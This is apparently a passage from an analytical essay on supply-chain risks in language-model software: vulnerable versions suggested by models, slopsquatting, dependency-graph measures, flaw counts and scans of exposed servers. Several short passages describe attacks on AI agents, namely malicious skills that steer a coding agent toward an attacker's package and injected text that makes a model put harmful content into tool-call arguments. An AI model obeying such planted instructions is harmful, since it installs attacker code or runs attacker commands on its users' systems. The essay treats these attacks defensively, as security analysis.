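*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. Each model specified library versions in two ways, either in a comment beside each import or in a separate requirements file. The researchers then looked up the versions in a database of known flaws.

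In comments, the models gave a version for 27% to 95% of library uses, depending on the model. In requirements files, the range was 6% to 59%. When the models gave versions in comments, between 36.7% and 55.7% of tasks included at least one version with a known flaw. Most of the flaws were public before the models' training data ended. The models also tended to pick the same old releases. For the HTTP library `requests`, 75% of their version comments specified 2.31.0.

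These rates cover only libraries with at least one recorded CVE, so they are a poor guide to Python code in general. Where a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. GPT-5.4 gave versions for just 6% of library uses in requirements files, so the researchers must have supplied most of the flawed versions counted there. The comment format is more informative for models like GPT-5.4, which nearly always gave a version there. Many of the chosen versions also failed to install, which a developer would notice. Only 7.6% to 26.3% of tasks both contained a flawed version and passed the study's compatibility check.

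Telling the models to avoid flawed versions barely helped. GPT-5.4's share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the models a list of safer versions cut the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some flaws remained because a few libraries had no clean release and the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

Agents working on real projects do better than this, though apparently worse than people. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the dependencies that agents added or updated had an already public flaw, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version existed in 87% of the agents' cases. The agents introduced 924 flawed dependencies and fixed 826, while the humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The difference in fixes may partly reflect the different tasks the two groups were given. The pull requests in the study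 also predate the agents of 2026.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one usually fails, but an attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of nonexistent packages and register malicious packages under those names. This technique is called slopsquatting. The next developer who follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code.

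Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on models from 2023 and 2024. In the earlier test, 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open models were of packages that didn't exist. Churilov gave the same prompts, nearly 40,000 in all, to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live PyPI and npm registries. The rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%.

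An earlier version of the study reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because it counted some correct code as wrong when a Python module's name differed from its package's name. The Pillow package, for example, installs a module called PIL.

Smaller open models still hallucinate packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports average hallucination rates of 38% to 48% for the smaller models in three families and 18% to 28% for the larger ones. That test covered other programming languages too, including Rust and Ruby, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Churilov's.

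All five models that Churilov tested suggested the same 104 names of packages that don't exist. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once, although registry rules block some of them. Few attackers seem to have tried so far. Of the 2,282 nonexistent packages in the study, 25 had their names registered within about six months. At least one of those 25 contained malware, but some of the others may belong to researchers or people protecting the name. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months, which had no visible effect on registrations, though only a large effect would have been visible. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which malware had been published before the registries removed it.

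The study didn't test agents that can search a registry before recommending a package. Such a search should catch a name that nobody has registered, but it won't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the search will then find a package.

Attackers can also influence which packages a model chooses instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trust Me, Import This* that a skill whose purpose seems ordinary can make a coding agent more likely to choose an attacker's package during unrelated work. The scanners they tried had trouble detecting such skills.

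If the developers of the invented service use a coding agent, they could let it use the packages in the lock file freely but require a person to approve any new one. That person would need to check who publishes the package and whether the service needs it, because slopsquatting and malicious skills can both lead the agent to a harmful package that does exist on PyPI.

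## Packages that many others rely on

The harm from a bad release depends partly on how many other packages require the package. In the document service, a flaw in the PDF parser can affect only the retrieval framework, while a flaw in the tokeniser can affect three packages. The gap is much wider on PyPI, where *PyPitfall* found more than 100,000 packages that rely on the HTTP library urllib3, directly or through others, while most packages have no dependents. Researchers study these differences with dependency graphs, which work well for finding popular packages but are easy to misread, because a link shows only that one package lists another as a dependency.

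### Dependents and betweenness

In a dependency graph, arrows run from each package to the packages it requires. A package's direct dependents are those with an arrow to it, and its transitive dependents are those that depend on it only through other packages.

Seven arrows connect the packages in the invented service. The HTTP client and the tokeniser have two direct dependents each. Counting indirect dependents raises the tokeniser's total to three, because the retrieval framework depends on the gateway client, which depends on the tokeniser. The HTTP client's total stays at two because the retrieval framework already depends on it directly.

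Some studies count every route to a package instead of counting the package once, which gives much larger numbers. In the retrieval framework's tree, for example, the HTTP client occurs twice, once directly and once under the gateway client, but pip installs it only once. *PyPitfall* reports that setuptools, a tool for building Python packages, occurs 7.3 million times in the dependency trees it analysed, or about 19 times per package analysed.

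Another measure, betweenness, captures how often a package lies on the shortest route between two others. For a package $v$ it is

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from package $s$ to package $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. If we follow the arrows in the example, only one shortest route has a package in the middle, the one from the retrieval framework through the gateway client to the tokeniser. The gateway client scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Analysts sometimes ignore the direction of the arrows, which creates many more routes.

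| Package | Direct dependents | All dependents | Betweenness, following arrows | Betweenness, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway client | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Retrieval framework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Inference server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| HTTP client | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokeniser | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| PDF parser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Numerical library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither version of betweenness is a good guide to how far a flaw can spread. When routes must follow the arrows, the tokeniser scores 0 despite having the most dependents, because it requires nothing and so no route continues past it. When the arrows are ignored, the inference server scores 5 because it connects the numerical library to the other five packages. But a flaw in the numerical library would affect the inference server and spread no further, because no other package requires that server.

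### How concentrated PyPI is

Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, built a graph of PyPI in February 2026 with 718,750 packages and 2,070,814 links. They wanted to know which packages would matter most to PyPI as a whole if their maintenance improved or collapsed. Their measure of a package's impact is

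$$E(p) = \Delta m_p \cdot \sum_{q} o_{p,q}$$

Here $\Delta m_p$ is the change in the package's maintenance score, which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects recent activity in its code repository. The sum includes the package itself and everything that relies on it, directly or indirectly. 730 packages, 0.10% of the total, accounted for about 80% of the impact.

Part of that concentration comes from the formula, which counts a package again for everything that relies on it. If every score in the invented service changed by the same amount, the tokeniser would count four times (for itself and three dependents) out of a total of 15. The tokeniser and the HTTP client would together have 47% of the impact, which is not unusually concentrated for a project of seven packages. Still, 80% in a thousandth of the registry is far more than we would expect from this effect alone, and none of 10,000 random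 sets of 730 packages came close to that share.

The formula also gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a dependent with millions of users. Download counts would partly correct for this, but they rank packages quite differently. Tsakpinis and colleagues compared downloads with PageRank, a measure that rates a package highly if highly rated packages require it, and found a rank correlation of only 0.31. A package can be central to the graph without many downloads, or the reverse.

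Of the 730 packages, 311 had a single maintainer. The count is rough because the team treated any repository under a personal account as having one maintainer, even if other people contribute. Still, it suggests that some of the accounts attackers would most like to steal belong to individuals, with no organisation behind them.

### TensorFlow and PyTorch in 2021

Machine-learning software used to depend more obviously on a few central packages. Gao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, mapped the packages that relied on TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for training neural networks, as of November 2021. They found 2,567 packages for TensorFlow and 3,278 for PyTorch, including those that relied on a framework only through other packages.

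Next they removed the frameworks to see how else the packages were linked. Without TensorFlow, 65.2% of its packages had no remaining links, compared with 37.6% for PyTorch. An algorithm that groups densely linked packages sorted the rest into 131 clusters for TensorFlow and 100 for PyTorch. Many clusters were only pairs, but clusters with several levels of dependents held 70.7% of the remaining TensorFlow packages and 92.9% of the PyTorch ones. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, had 943 dependents. A flaw in it could therefore have affected more than a quarter of PyTorch's supply chain even if PyTorch itself had none.

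By late 2021, 364 packages had dropped TensorFlow and everything built on it from their requirements, and 201 had done the same with PyTorch. Gao and colleagues searched code changes, issue reports and release notes for the reasons, and found them for 83 of the packages that dropped TensorFlow and 44 of those that dropped PyTorch. Some packages gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Dropped TensorFlow (83 packages) | Dropped PyTorch (44 packages) |
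|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with other packages, hardware or operating systems | 23 | 10 |
| Framework unused, or assumed to be present already | 15 | 4 |
| Better performance | 16 | 7 |
| Simpler functionality | 9 | 13 |
| Support for other frameworks | 3 | 5 |
| Easier installation in different environments | 15 | 1 |
| Smaller installation | 10 | 13 |

Many of the conflicts arose because TensorFlow came in three packages for different hardware, and installing one overwrote another. PyTorch came as a single package, which avoided this problem but took up a lot of space. Security isn't among the reasons, although dropping a large framework that a program never uses is one of the easier ways to shrink its attack surface.

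Some of the departures were also less complete than they appear in a dependency graph. A few developers made TensorFlow an optional extra, and others told users to install the right version themselves. Their programs could still load TensorFlow on a user's machine, with the same flaws as before, but the graph no longer showed the dependency. A dependency graph can therefore miss links as well as exaggerate them.

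### The move to language-model packages

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain*, tried to similarly map language-model software, which has no single framework to start from. They searched PyPI and npm for words such as "LLM", "GPT", "agent" and "prompt", which returned 54,393 packages. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify each package's relevance from its description, and reviewed the unclear cases by hand. That left 13,486 packages, with 28,704 links.

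An earlier version of the study used a filter to narrow 44,303 packages to 15,725. The researchers checked a random sample of 238 by hand and agreed with the filter's decision in about 95% of cases. In that version's graph, roughly 63% of the packages had no link to any other. The rest formed 404 overlapping dependency trees, of which 79.7% had fewer than five packages and the largest had 3,094. Most of the language-model packages the search found are therefore small projects that nobody else builds on.

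About 99.3% of packages had fewer than five direct dependents, but a few had far more. The `openai` package, a client for OpenAI's models, had 1,891. Pandas, a library for working with tables of data, had 1,864, and Hugging Face's transformers library had 1,043.

Pandas is an old, general-purpose library, but the position of `openai` reflects a change since 2021. TensorFlow and PyTorch run models on the user's own machine, whereas `openai` sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. In 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source packages, listed 3,055 dependent packages for `openai`, possibly with duplicates, and about 453 million downloads from PyPI in one month. For comparison, PyTorch's whole supply chain had 3,278 packages in 2021, including indirect dependents. A client for a paid service also needs a key to that service, so an attacker who hijacked a release would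 find a key worth stealing in nearly every working installation.

LLM gateways, which may hold keys to several services, made up 23.47% of the packages, or about 3,165. That share would be a poor basis for a forecast because it was only 7.21%, or 1,134 packages, in the earlier version.

Plugins and other external tools were the largest group in that version, at 44.26%. In both versions, DeepSeek-V3 assigned each package to a single category, although many packages serve several purposes. When a category's share triples between versions, the change probably comes more from how the packages were found and sorted than from the software itself.

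The keyword search also affects which hubs can appear, because Hu and colleagues added a missing dependency to the graph only if it counted as related to language models. The graph can therefore omit general-purpose libraries underneath a hub, even though every user of the hub relies on them. For example, the `openai` client sends its requests through an HTTP library called HTTPX2, according to OpenAI. A graph of the invented service built by the same rule might omit the HTTP client and the PDF parser. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from the import statements in projects' code.

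The top hub may also combine two different packages. Hu and colleagues label it version 4.96.0, which fits OpenAI's JavaScript client. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-node v4.97.0* (2025) dates that client's next minor version to May 2025, while NewReleases' *pypi openai 1.76.0* (2025) shows the Python client at 1.76.0 in April. The Python client had reached only 3.41.0 by October 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Since the study allows links between npm and PyPI, some of the 1,891 dependents may be Python packages that the graph attached to the JavaScript client. This matters for security because a hijacked npm release wouldn't reach anyone who installs the client from PyPI.

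The study swaps the meanings of in-degree and out-degree, the numbers of arrows into and out of a package, between the section that builds the graph and the section on risk. The examples make the intended meaning clear enough, since `openai` can hardly require 1,891 other packages. But someone who applied the wrong definition to the data would list the packages with the most requirements, such as langflow-nightly with 19, and might mistake them for hubs.

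### Bridges between clusters

Hu and colleagues also looked for bridges, packages that connect otherwise separate parts of the graph. They scored each package by dividing its betweenness by its degree, which is its number of links. Their main example, language-model-toolkit, has a betweenness of 85,891 and only two links, so it scores about 42,945. They argue that a compromise of this package could spread widely.

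That is hard to believe of a package with two links. If the calculation followed the arrows, the package must require one package and have one direct dependent, so a bad release could spread only through that dependent. If the calculation ignored direction, the package might have no dependents at all. The inference server in the invented service has none, but with two links and a betweenness of 5 it scores 2.5, while the HTTP client, which two packages require, scores 0. Hu and colleagues describe language-model-toolkit as connecting the trees of `openai`, pandas and two other libraries, which sounds more like a program that uses those libraries than one that others need.

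Dividing by degree also lowers the scores of hubs. In the earlier version's graph, 5,853 packages had at least one link, which makes about 34.3 million ordered pairs. Even if `openai` lay on the shortest route between every pair, its score after dividing by its 1,891 dependents would be about 18,100, less than half that of language-model-toolkit. The score might help someone study how separate groups of developers share code, but a security team would do better to count dependents.

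### How far flaws spread

To estimate how far flaws spread, Hu and colleagues traced 180 known flaws through the graph and counted the affected packages at each layer, or number of steps from the flawed package. Of these, 148 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the sample partly reflects where those people chose to look.

| Layer | Mean | Median | Maximum |
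|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

At layer 2, a few flaws account for most of the spread. Flaws there affected 142 packages on average, but half affected five or fewer. If nine flaws affect five packages each and a tenth affects 1,043, for example, the median is 5 but the mean is 108.8. A team that expected each flaw to affect 142 packages would overestimate most flaws and underestimate the worst one by a factor of seven.

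The averages for each layer seem to cover only the flaws that reached it. At layers 4 and 5 the median equals the maximum, which would be very strange if the averages included flaws that never got that far. The rise in the mean from 142.1 to 237.8 up to the third layer may therefore not mean that flaws spread more widely, since the mean can rise simply because flaws with few dependents drop out of the calculation. Several flaws in one package would also produce the same count, which may be why so many reached exactly 82 packages.

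Layer 1 is also puzzling because its maximum is 59, while transformers alone has 1,043 direct dependents. Layer 1 may consist of the affected versions of the flawed package itself, in which case direct dependents first appear at layer 2. The means for the first three layers are also identical in both versions of the study, although the set of packages changed, so the researchers may not have recalculated them.

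More seriously, a link doesn't prove that the dependent installs a flawed version. The study's main example is CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in transformers versions before 4.36.0 that the study traces to 1,336 downstream packages. Yet the study's maximum at layer 2, 1,043, equals the number of direct dependents it lists for transformers 4.49.0, which doesn't have this flaw. If that maximum belongs to CVE-2023-6730, the study counted packages that would install a repaired version.

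*PyPitfall* handles versions more carefully. For each dependency, it compares the set of versions a package accepts, $S$, with the set of flawed versions, $V$. If $S \subseteq V$, any successful installation includes the flaw. If the sets only overlap, the package may or may not install a flawed version. Using 67 known flaws, the study found 4,655 packages that must install a flawed version and 141,044 that accept one but might not install it. For one flaw in urllib3, CVE-2024-37891, the numbers were 1,906 and 100,210, so fewer than 2% of the packages that a simple graph would mark as affected were certain to install the flaw.

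Even this comparison is approximate, because the program checked one requirement at a time. If one dependency allows a flawed version of urllib3 and another excludes it, pip can't install that version, but the program still counts the package as one that could be installed with it. The program can also miss cases in which two requirements together allow only flawed versions.

A program can install and import a flawed library without ever calling the function that contains the flaw. Gao and colleagues checked samples of packages and found that 93.3% of those in TensorFlow's supply chain and 98.8% of those in PyTorch's imported the dependencies they declared, so most links represent real use of some kind, though not necessarily of the flawed function. If a flaw turned up in the invented service's tokeniser, the graph would give the developers three packages to check, and the lock file would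 show whether they had installed an affected version.

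## Known flaws and exposed services

Finding a flawed version of the tokeniser in the lock file doesn't mean that a stranger can attack the invented service. Reports on the security of machine-learning software often blur four claims:

1. A flaw exists, and somebody has recorded it.
2. A particular version of a package contains the flaw.
3. Somebody has installed that version.
4. Outsiders can reach the installation, over the internet or by sending it input some other way.

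Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and usually harder to measure. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* and *PyPitfall* compared flawed versions with the versions that projects accept, but did not check what anyone had installed. Only *SoK* also looked for running services that outsiders can reach. None of the four studies covers installations on private networks, which are probably the majority.

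### Where the recorded flaws are

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues gathered flaws reported between January 2023 and October 2024 from public databases, a bug-bounty platform and security companies. They kept 529 flaws in 77 projects. The model and application layers of the supply chain have almost the same number of flaws per project, but the number varies widely within each layer.

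| Kind of software | Projects | Flaws | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front ends and applications | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Retrieval frameworks | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Data pipelines | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Vector databases | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

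Front ends and operations tools account for 63% of the flaws. Many of these programs are web applications, with logins, file uploads and pages that display user input, and they have the flaws typical of such software. Path traversal, in which a file name like `../../keys.txt` makes a program access files outside its intended folder, accounts for 121 of the 529 flaws. Injection, in which a program treats part of its input as a command, accounts for another 91. These shares depend on how the study defined its categories. Its first version put 45.7% of the flaws under "improper resource control", a category so broad that it probably included path traversal.

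Of the 529 flaws, 300 had a fix when the researchers collected their data. They read the code changes and the discussions between bug finders and maintainers, and judged 24 of the fixes (8%) ineffective. Those 24 led to 34 further flaws, which are counted among the 529.

One failed fix was in LlamaIndex, a retrieval framework. One of its features had a model write Python code and then ran that code, so an attacker could run commands on the server by submitting a crafted question. The maintainers' patch rejected code containing certain patterns, such as names with underscores. Somebody then wrote an attack without underscores, and the flaw got a second CVE number. MLflow, which keeps records of training runs, had a similar problem with path traversal. Its check missed two dots when they were URL-encoded. The repaired check decoded its input too many times, so a more elaborate encoding still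 got through.

A team that updates to the "fixed" version can therefore still have the flaw, and a scanner won't report it until somebody records the failed fix. The true failure rate may be above 8%, since a bad fix is easiest to notice after someone bypasses it.

### Two meanings of "specific to language models"

Wang and colleagues call a flaw specific to language models if it arises from something distinctive about these systems, such as model files, prompt templates or generated output. By that rule, 98 of the 529 flaws (18.5%) are specific and the rest are traditional.

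| Group | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loading models, templates and data | 54 | LiteLLM, an LLM gateway, could run code hidden in a model's chat template |
| Trusting generated output | 24 | LangChain, an agent framework, could run a harmful database query written by a manipulated model |
| Operations workflows | 16 | Lunary, a monitoring tool, let one organisation's users edit another's prompts |
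| Distributed training | 4 | PyTorch's main training process could run commands sent by a worker machine |

The last two groups fit the rule poorly. Lunary lacked a permission check, a mistake that can occur in any software with more than one customer. The researchers trace this group to traditional kinds of attack. Without the last two groups, the share falls to 14.7%. Model files aren't unique to language models either, since an image classifier can also be distributed as a pickle file. If we count only flaws in which the model's output carries the attack, 24 remain, or 4.5%.

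Shifat and colleagues classified packages instead of flaws. They searched GitHub's advisory database, a public record of flaws in open-source packages, for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 packages. They called a package LLM-associated if it would lose its main purpose without language models. 84 packages met this definition, and they had 226 of the advisories. Another 16, including Keras and the vector database Milvus, were "possibly" associated, because they work without language models but often appear alongside them. The remaining 33 packages had little to do with language models, and their advisories, about an eighth of the total, were included mostly because they matched a keyword.

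About 77% of these advisories therefore concern LLM-associated packages, while only 18.5% of the flaws in the other study are specific to language models. The figures are compatible because a package made for language models can have a flaw that isn't specific to them.

| Flaw | Classified by the flaw | Classified by the package |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway's login check allows database commands | Traditional | LLM-associated |
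| Keras runs code while loading a model | Specific | Possibly associated |
| LangChain runs a query from a manipulated model | Specific | LLM-associated |

Classifying by package is more useful for deciding which packages to watch, and classifying by type of flaw is more useful for deciding whether existing security tools will work. For example, a tool built to find ordinary database injection may not recognise a model's output as a source of hostile input.

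### Exposure that the records leave out

GitHub's advisories label each flaw with one or more entries from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The 295 advisories used 99 different labels. The most common were code injection, with 24 uses, and command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software has brought no new class of coding weakness.

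That seems broadly right, though the method makes a new class of flaw hard to find, because whoever writes an advisory has to pick from the existing CWE catalogue. The catalogue also already covers some language-model flaws. Wang and colleagues discuss several under CWE-1426, a category for programs that fail to check the output of generative AI.

An ordinary weakness can still be exposed in an unusual way. To study this, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 advisories from the associated and possibly associated packages. Two of them independently labelled each advisory using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. They labelled 20 advisories "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more power to act than it should, and 18 "prompt injection", where an attacker's text changes what the model does. More than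 a third of the advisories had at least two labels.

In one advisory, an attacker's text influences the model, which puts harmful content into the arguments of a tool call. The program passes those arguments, unchecked, to a component that executes them. A label such as "command injection" describes only the last step, and GitHub's records have no structured field for the earlier ones. In the invented document service, any customer can upload a file for the model to read, so an attacker could influence a tool's arguments even though only the model writes them. A developer who reads that an attacker must control those arguments might miss this and assume that the service is safe.

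The most common label was "supply chain", with 44 advisories. OWASP's category covers risks from dependencies and tools in general, and these advisories included flaws such as missing login checks, so the count doesn't mean that attackers hijacked 44 packages. A label that broad was likely to be the most common in a database of package flaws.

### Why flaw counts follow attention

The number of recorded flaws in a project is roughly

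$$R = F \times d$$

where $F$ is the number of flaws in the code and $d$ is the share that somebody has found and reported. Suppose that one PDF parser has 20 flaws, of which people have found 10%, and another has 10 flaws, of which people have found 60%. The first has two recorded flaws and the second has six. Someone who compared the records would choose the parser with twice as many flaws.

Money affects $d$. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 597 candidate flaws, 397 of which came from the bug-bounty platform huntr. When the same flaw appeared in several sources, the researchers seem to have credited it to huntr, so some of the 397 may have become public without a bounty. Still, payments probably influenced where people looked. The researchers selected 567 popular repositories, but the 529 flaws in the study's first version came from only 75 of them. Some of the other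 492 may be very well written, but it's unlikely that all of them are.

TensorFlow is a more extreme case. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* collected 890 flaws in the packages that 52 language-model repositories import. Of the 239 disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws. The yearly total then declined. The peak probably came from people searching TensorFlow unusually hard that year, rather than from its code becoming much worse and then recovering.

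Across the whole study, TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible had 71% of the flaws. The number of repositories using a package correlated only weakly with its number of flaws (0.15, which could easily be chance), so popularity isn't a good substitute for scrutiny.

One discovery can also lead to several more, as when Oligo's researchers found Llama Stack's unsafe message handling in other projects too. A project will accumulate more CVE numbers if people test its fixes carefully and notice the ones that fail.

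Recorded flaws deserve prompt attention because attackers can read the records too. But a library with no recorded flaws may be one that nobody has examined.

### What the version studies measured

In the study of 52 repositories, 75.8% of the projects included a flawed dependency version, and flaws took a median of 56.2 months to become public.

The 75.8% is 25 of the 33 repositories that had a requirements file or similar configuration. The researchers had no versions to check for the other 19, some of which may also have flawed dependencies. The 25 are 48% of the full sample of 52.

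The researchers also counted a version range as flawed if it contained any flawed version. A requirement for version 2.0 or newer would count if 2.0 had a flaw, even if pip would install a clean 2.9. By this measure, 28.5% of the ranges were flawed, compared with 19.8% of the exact versions. The flawed exact versions are more worrying, since anyone who follows the file will install them. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required exactly version 4.28.1 of transformers, which had known flaws. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the projects used the flawed code. The repositories also hold model code, and many may not be running as services anywhere.

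The 56.2 months run from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure. An earlier study of Python packages by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab found a median of 39 months. The study of language-model repositories suggests that their dependencies may have received less scrutiny than more mature Python packages.

That explanation is possible, but the comparison is weak. So many of the flaws are in three packages that the median may mostly reflect the history of those packages. If a large search in 2021 found mistakes from TensorFlow's early versions, the delays would be long because nobody had looked earlier. The starting date can also be wrong. If a record simply lists all versions before the fix as affected, the delay is measured from the package's first release, even if the mistake was introduced years later.

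The delay after a flaw becomes public is shorter, but by then attackers can read about the flaw too. For 28% of the flaws, the fix came only after disclosure, a median of 25 days later. Maintainers of the model repositories who made security-related updates typically did so 11 days after the fixed version appeared. But only 9 of the 52 repositories had any identifiable security-related changes, so the 11-day figure describes the more attentive projects.

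*PyPitfall* avoids one of these problems by counting packages that require a flawed version separately from those that permit one. A package that permits a flawed version can be a risk on an old machine, because pip keeps an installed version if it satisfies the new requirement.

The urllib3 results show how differently the two counts behave.

| Flaw in urllib3 | Packages that require a flawed version | Packages that permit one |
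|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-7212 | 60 | 99,277 |
| CVE-2021-28363 | 46 | 99,666 |
| CVE-2023-43804 | 1,732 | 100,180 |
| CVE-2024-37891 | 1,906 | 100,210 |

The number of packages that require a flawed version of urllib3 varies about fortyfold from flaw to flaw, while the number that permit one hardly changes. The count of packages that permit a flawed version is therefore close to a count of everything that relies on urllib3, and is little help in assessing any particular flaw. The count of packages that require one is a better guide to which packages need a change from their maintainers.

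A critical review of *PyPitfall* in the newsletter nocomplexity objects that the researchers found their 67 flaws by searching for "Python library", although "package" and "module" are more usual terms, and that they published neither their code nor their data. The review adds that the 4,655 packages that require a flawed version are only 1.2% of those analysed, and that PyPI contains many hobby projects and abandoned packages, while most business applications are never published there.

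*PyPitfall* itself says that its narrow search missed flaws, so the true counts are probably higher. The narrow search also makes the totals depend heavily on a few packages, with urllib3 alone accounting for 41% of the packages that require a flawed version and 71% of those that permit one. The objection about hobby projects suggests that the counts overstate the harm, since a flawed package that nobody runs can't hurt anyone. The missing data may be the most serious problem, because without it other researchers can't easily correct for the missed flaws or the unused packages.

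### Scanning for exposed services

To find running services, Wang and colleagues first looked for a fingerprint, meaning text or an icon that identifies a product. For example, the front page of Ollama, a program for running models locally, displays "Ollama is running". They then checked which addresses still responded, obtained each service's version number, and compared it with the versions affected by known flaws. Ollama reports its version at a fixed path, `/api/version`, while Gradio, a tool for making model demonstrations, includes it in the web page.

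The search found 353,211 services, of which 63,243 were live. Of the live ones, 28,870 (45.6%) had a version with a remotely exploitable flaw.

| Product | Use | Live services | With a flawed version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | Building applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | Running models | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio | Demonstrations | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
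| RAGFlow | Document retrieval | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| TensorBoard | Training charts | 317 | 0 | 0% |

Dify, Open WebUI and Ollama account for 92% of the flawed services. The overall figure of 45.6% is an average over the products the scan could recognise, and it would change if Gradio were more popular or RAGFlow less popular. It is therefore not the chance that a typical machine-learning service is open to attack.

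A version number can make a service look more vulnerable than it is. The service's owner may have patched the code without changing the number, as Linux distributors often do, or turned off the feature that contains the flaw. A login page in front of the service may also block the dangerous requests but allow requests for the version number.

Some of the services may be decoys. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama's responses, including its version number, with no model behind it. A scan that trusted those responses would count the decoy as an exposed server. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) warns that an open port isn't enough evidence of a language-model server, and requires signs of both the application and a model before confirming one.

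Scans can also miss a flawed service if its owner has changed the page title or hidden the version, and they miss any flaw that nobody has recorded. Knowing the version of Open WebUI isn't enough to determine which PDF parser or native libraries are installed with it. Most importantly for libraries, input can reach a component that has no internet address of its own. In the invented service, the PDF parser is exposed because any customer can upload a file to it, but a scan would find only the company's website.

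With made-up error rates, we can see how much this might matter. Suppose that 20% of the services marked as flawed were actually safe, and that 10% of the others had a flaw the scan missed. The true share would be

$$0.456 \times 0.8 + 0.544 \times 0.1 \approx 0.42$$

The two errors partly cancel, so the total could be about right even if the scan were wrong about thousands of individual services. A company that finds its address in such a scan should check the installation before drawing conclusions.

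Even the number of exposed servers depends on how they are counted. The scan found 100,706 Ollama services, but only 8,103 were live. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and another study's total of 152,137 over 362 days. A total over a year includes servers that ran only briefly, and may count a server again if its address changes.

### Attacks on exposed servers

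In 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in LiteLLM, the gateway with the chat-template problem. When a program sends LiteLLM a request, the gateway looks up the program's key in a database. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, some versions put the key directly into the database query. An attacker without a valid login could therefore send a "key" containing database commands and gain access to the database, and potentially to the credentials the gateway managed.

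*U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw by the end of April, days after it became public. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for dealing with it. NVD also published its record on 8 May, so a scanner that relied only on NVD would have missed the flaw during the first attacks.

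In June, CISA confirmed attacks on another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings. The test request could include a command for starting the server, and the gateway would run it. An attacker had to log in, but could use any user's account.

The first flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 and the second affected versions from 1.74.2, so version 1.80 had only the second. Version 1.83.7 fixed both, so a team that updated in response to the May warning was already protected in June.

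CISA's list records that attacks happened, but not how common they were. The four decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran give some idea of what an exposed server receives. Two were in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, and over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, they recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Each decoy had between 717 and 1,423 different visitors, or about 9 to 17 new ones a day.

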